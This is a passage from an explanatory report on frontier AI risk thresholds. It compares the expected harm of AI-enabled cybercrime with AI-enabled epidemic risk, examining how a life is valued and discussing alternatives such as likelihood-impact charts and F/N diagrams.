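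| California's SB 53 | 50, including serious injuries | $1 billion | $20 million |

The highest value is 200 times the lowest. But a definition such as "a million deaths or $100 billion" doesn't imply that the two are equally bad. Similarly, a doctor may tell parents to call if a fever goes above 39°C or lasts more than three days, without meaning that the two are equally serious.

Such a definition may involve little thought about the value of life. For the survey of 272 experts, Saeri and colleagues raised the financial level from $10 billion to $100 billion after pilot tests. This raised the implied value of a life from $10,000 to $100,000, although nobody had reconsidered what a life is worth.

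Righetti's figures are closer to a real exchange rate because they appear to express the same expected harm in two units. The SB 53 value is harder to interpret because the law counts a serious injury the same as a death.

These differences affect what counts as a catastrophe. At $500 billion a year, cybercrime costs $2.5 trillion over five years. If AI were responsible for 4% of that, the losses would be $100 billion. That would reach the top level of harm in the survey of 272 experts, alongside a million deaths, provided that the experts added up five years of separate crimes. It would be only a tenth of the $1 trillion in the forecasters' survey.

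### When the order reverses

Suppose AI increases cybercrime by 10%, at a cost of $50 billion a year. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by one percentage point, slightly less than the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the 2025 survey of biosecurity experts. The table shows the expected harm from this added epidemic risk, using the survey's minimum death toll and the average death toll in Righetti's model.

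| Deaths in the epidemic | Added expected deaths per year | At $100,000 per death | At $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| 2.5 million | 25,000 | $2.5 billion | $250 billion |

Cybercrime is the larger risk in three of the four cases. The epidemic is larger only in the case where it kills millions of people and each death is valued at millions of dollars. The two risks are equal when the number of deaths multiplied by the value per death is $5 trillion, as with 2.5 million deaths at $2 million each or 100,000 deaths at $50 million each.

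Uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime can also change the ranking. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, a 10% rise adds $10 billion, the same as the smaller epidemic at the higher value per death. The comparison also leaves out an epidemic's economic damage. If that damage were $5 trillion, a rise of one percentage point in the annual probability of an epidemic would add an expected $50 billion a year, excluding the deaths.

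The published estimates lead to the same disagreement. Anterola and colleagues put the added harm from cyber attacks at $67.9 billion, while Righetti puts the added harm from bioterrorism at 12,000 deaths. Valuing each death at $10 million brings the bioterrorism harm to $120 billion, more than the cyber harm, but valuing each at $100,000 brings it to only $1.2 billion. The cyber scenario is also closer, because it concerns a model that already exists, while Righetti's requires AI to raise novices' success in the laboratory by much more than the Active Site trial found.

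### The argument for a common unit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that common units would help companies divide their safety spending sensibly. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for each field may accept far more risk in one than in another without noticing. Suppose a safeguard costing $10 million would prevent $30 million of expected harm from cyber attacks, and another at the same price would prevent $200 million from biological attacks. A company that had estimated both harms in dollars would pay for the biological safeguard first.

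Common units also prevent misleading comparisons of percentages. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Anterola and colleagues cite work by Koessler and colleagues to support using expected harm. However, Koessler and colleagues treat expected value as only one way to set a limit on risk, and they recommend that estimates inform decisions without settling them. They think the estimates are still too unreliable for that, and that a company could use the uncertainty to get the low number it wants.

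They also accept that it is hard to put a value on a life, but argue that companies already do so implicitly whenever they release a model. Older industries have not settled the question either. According to a study they cite, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths varies by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

### Objections to expected harm

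Rare, extreme epidemics can determine whether biological or cyber harm comes out larger. Suppose that 99 epidemics in 100 would kill 100,000 people and one would kill 100 million. The average is about 1.1 million deaths, nine tenths of them from the one extreme epidemic. At $10 million per death, a one-percentage-point rise in the annual chance of an epidemic then adds $110 billion a year in expected harm, more than twice the $50 billion from cybercrime. But nobody has the data to tell whether the extreme case is one epidemic in 100 or one in 1,000, and at one in 1,000 the added harm falls to $20 billion, which makes cybercrime the larger risk.

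A real chance of 100 million deaths should still dominate the decision, but the comparison then depends on the number experts know least about.

Cyber attacks can also have extreme outcomes, and victim surveys cannot show how likely these are. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks against the American power grid. Such an attack would leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption caused by the worst recorded cyber attack on a grid.

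Another objection is that irreversible harm, such as death, deserves extra weight, since people can recover stolen money or earn it again. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for irreversible harms, and note that some regulators are also stricter about large accidents. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit on the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000 for one with 10 deaths and 1 in a billion for one with 1,000 deaths. Keeping expected deaths the same would only require a limit of 1 in 10 million for the larger accident, so the actual limit is 100 times stricter.

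Giving extra weight to the epidemic's harm could change how it compares with cybercrime. At $10 million per death, the epidemic with 100,000 deaths adds $10 billion a year. Multiplying that by five would make it equal to the 10% rise in cybercrime.

Giving extra weight to deaths in large disasters may save fewer lives overall, because a government that spends more to prevent each of those deaths has less to spend on preventing deaths in small disasters. If large disasters are worse because they also damage hospitals, supply chains or public order, assessors could add that damage to the estimate instead of using a multiplier.

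An expected harm figure also doesn't show how much is known about the risk. The cybercrime estimate could be wrong by a factor of several, but it comes from surveys of victims, and better surveys would improve it. In the forecasters' survey, the middle half of the answers about a human-caused epidemic spanned a factor of 200, and there is almost no record of attacks to check them against. If two risks each have an expected harm of $50 billion, it may still make sense to act on one immediately and fund more research on the other. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) accepts that risks should be on comparable scales, but says this does not require a single value for each, and warns against settling too early on simplified scores.

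### Showing likelihood and impact separately

Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by impact, but a chart can show the two separately, with one on each axis. The UK's National Risk Register uses such a chart to show very different dangers on one page, each as a reasonable worst-case scenario. On this kind of chart, ordinary cybercrime would be nearly certain, with moderate harm from each incident, while a human-caused epidemic would be unlikely but very harmful.

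A more precise version, which engineers call an F/N diagram, shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Regulators can draw their limit as a line across it and make the line steeper to be stricter about large accidents. Koessler and colleagues report that, at least for deaths, regulators more often set limits for several levels of severity than use a single expected value.

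If a chart shows deaths and financial losses on the same axis, someone has to decide how much financial loss belongs at the same level as 1,000 deaths, as MIT FutureTech did for its survey. Separate charts would avoid this, but they would not show whether a government with a limited budget should spend it on preventing cybercrime or epidemics.

A government could publish the chart with the value per death at which its decision would change. In the example with 2.5 million deaths, that value is $2 million, so people who value a life at more than that would know to support spending on epidemics first.
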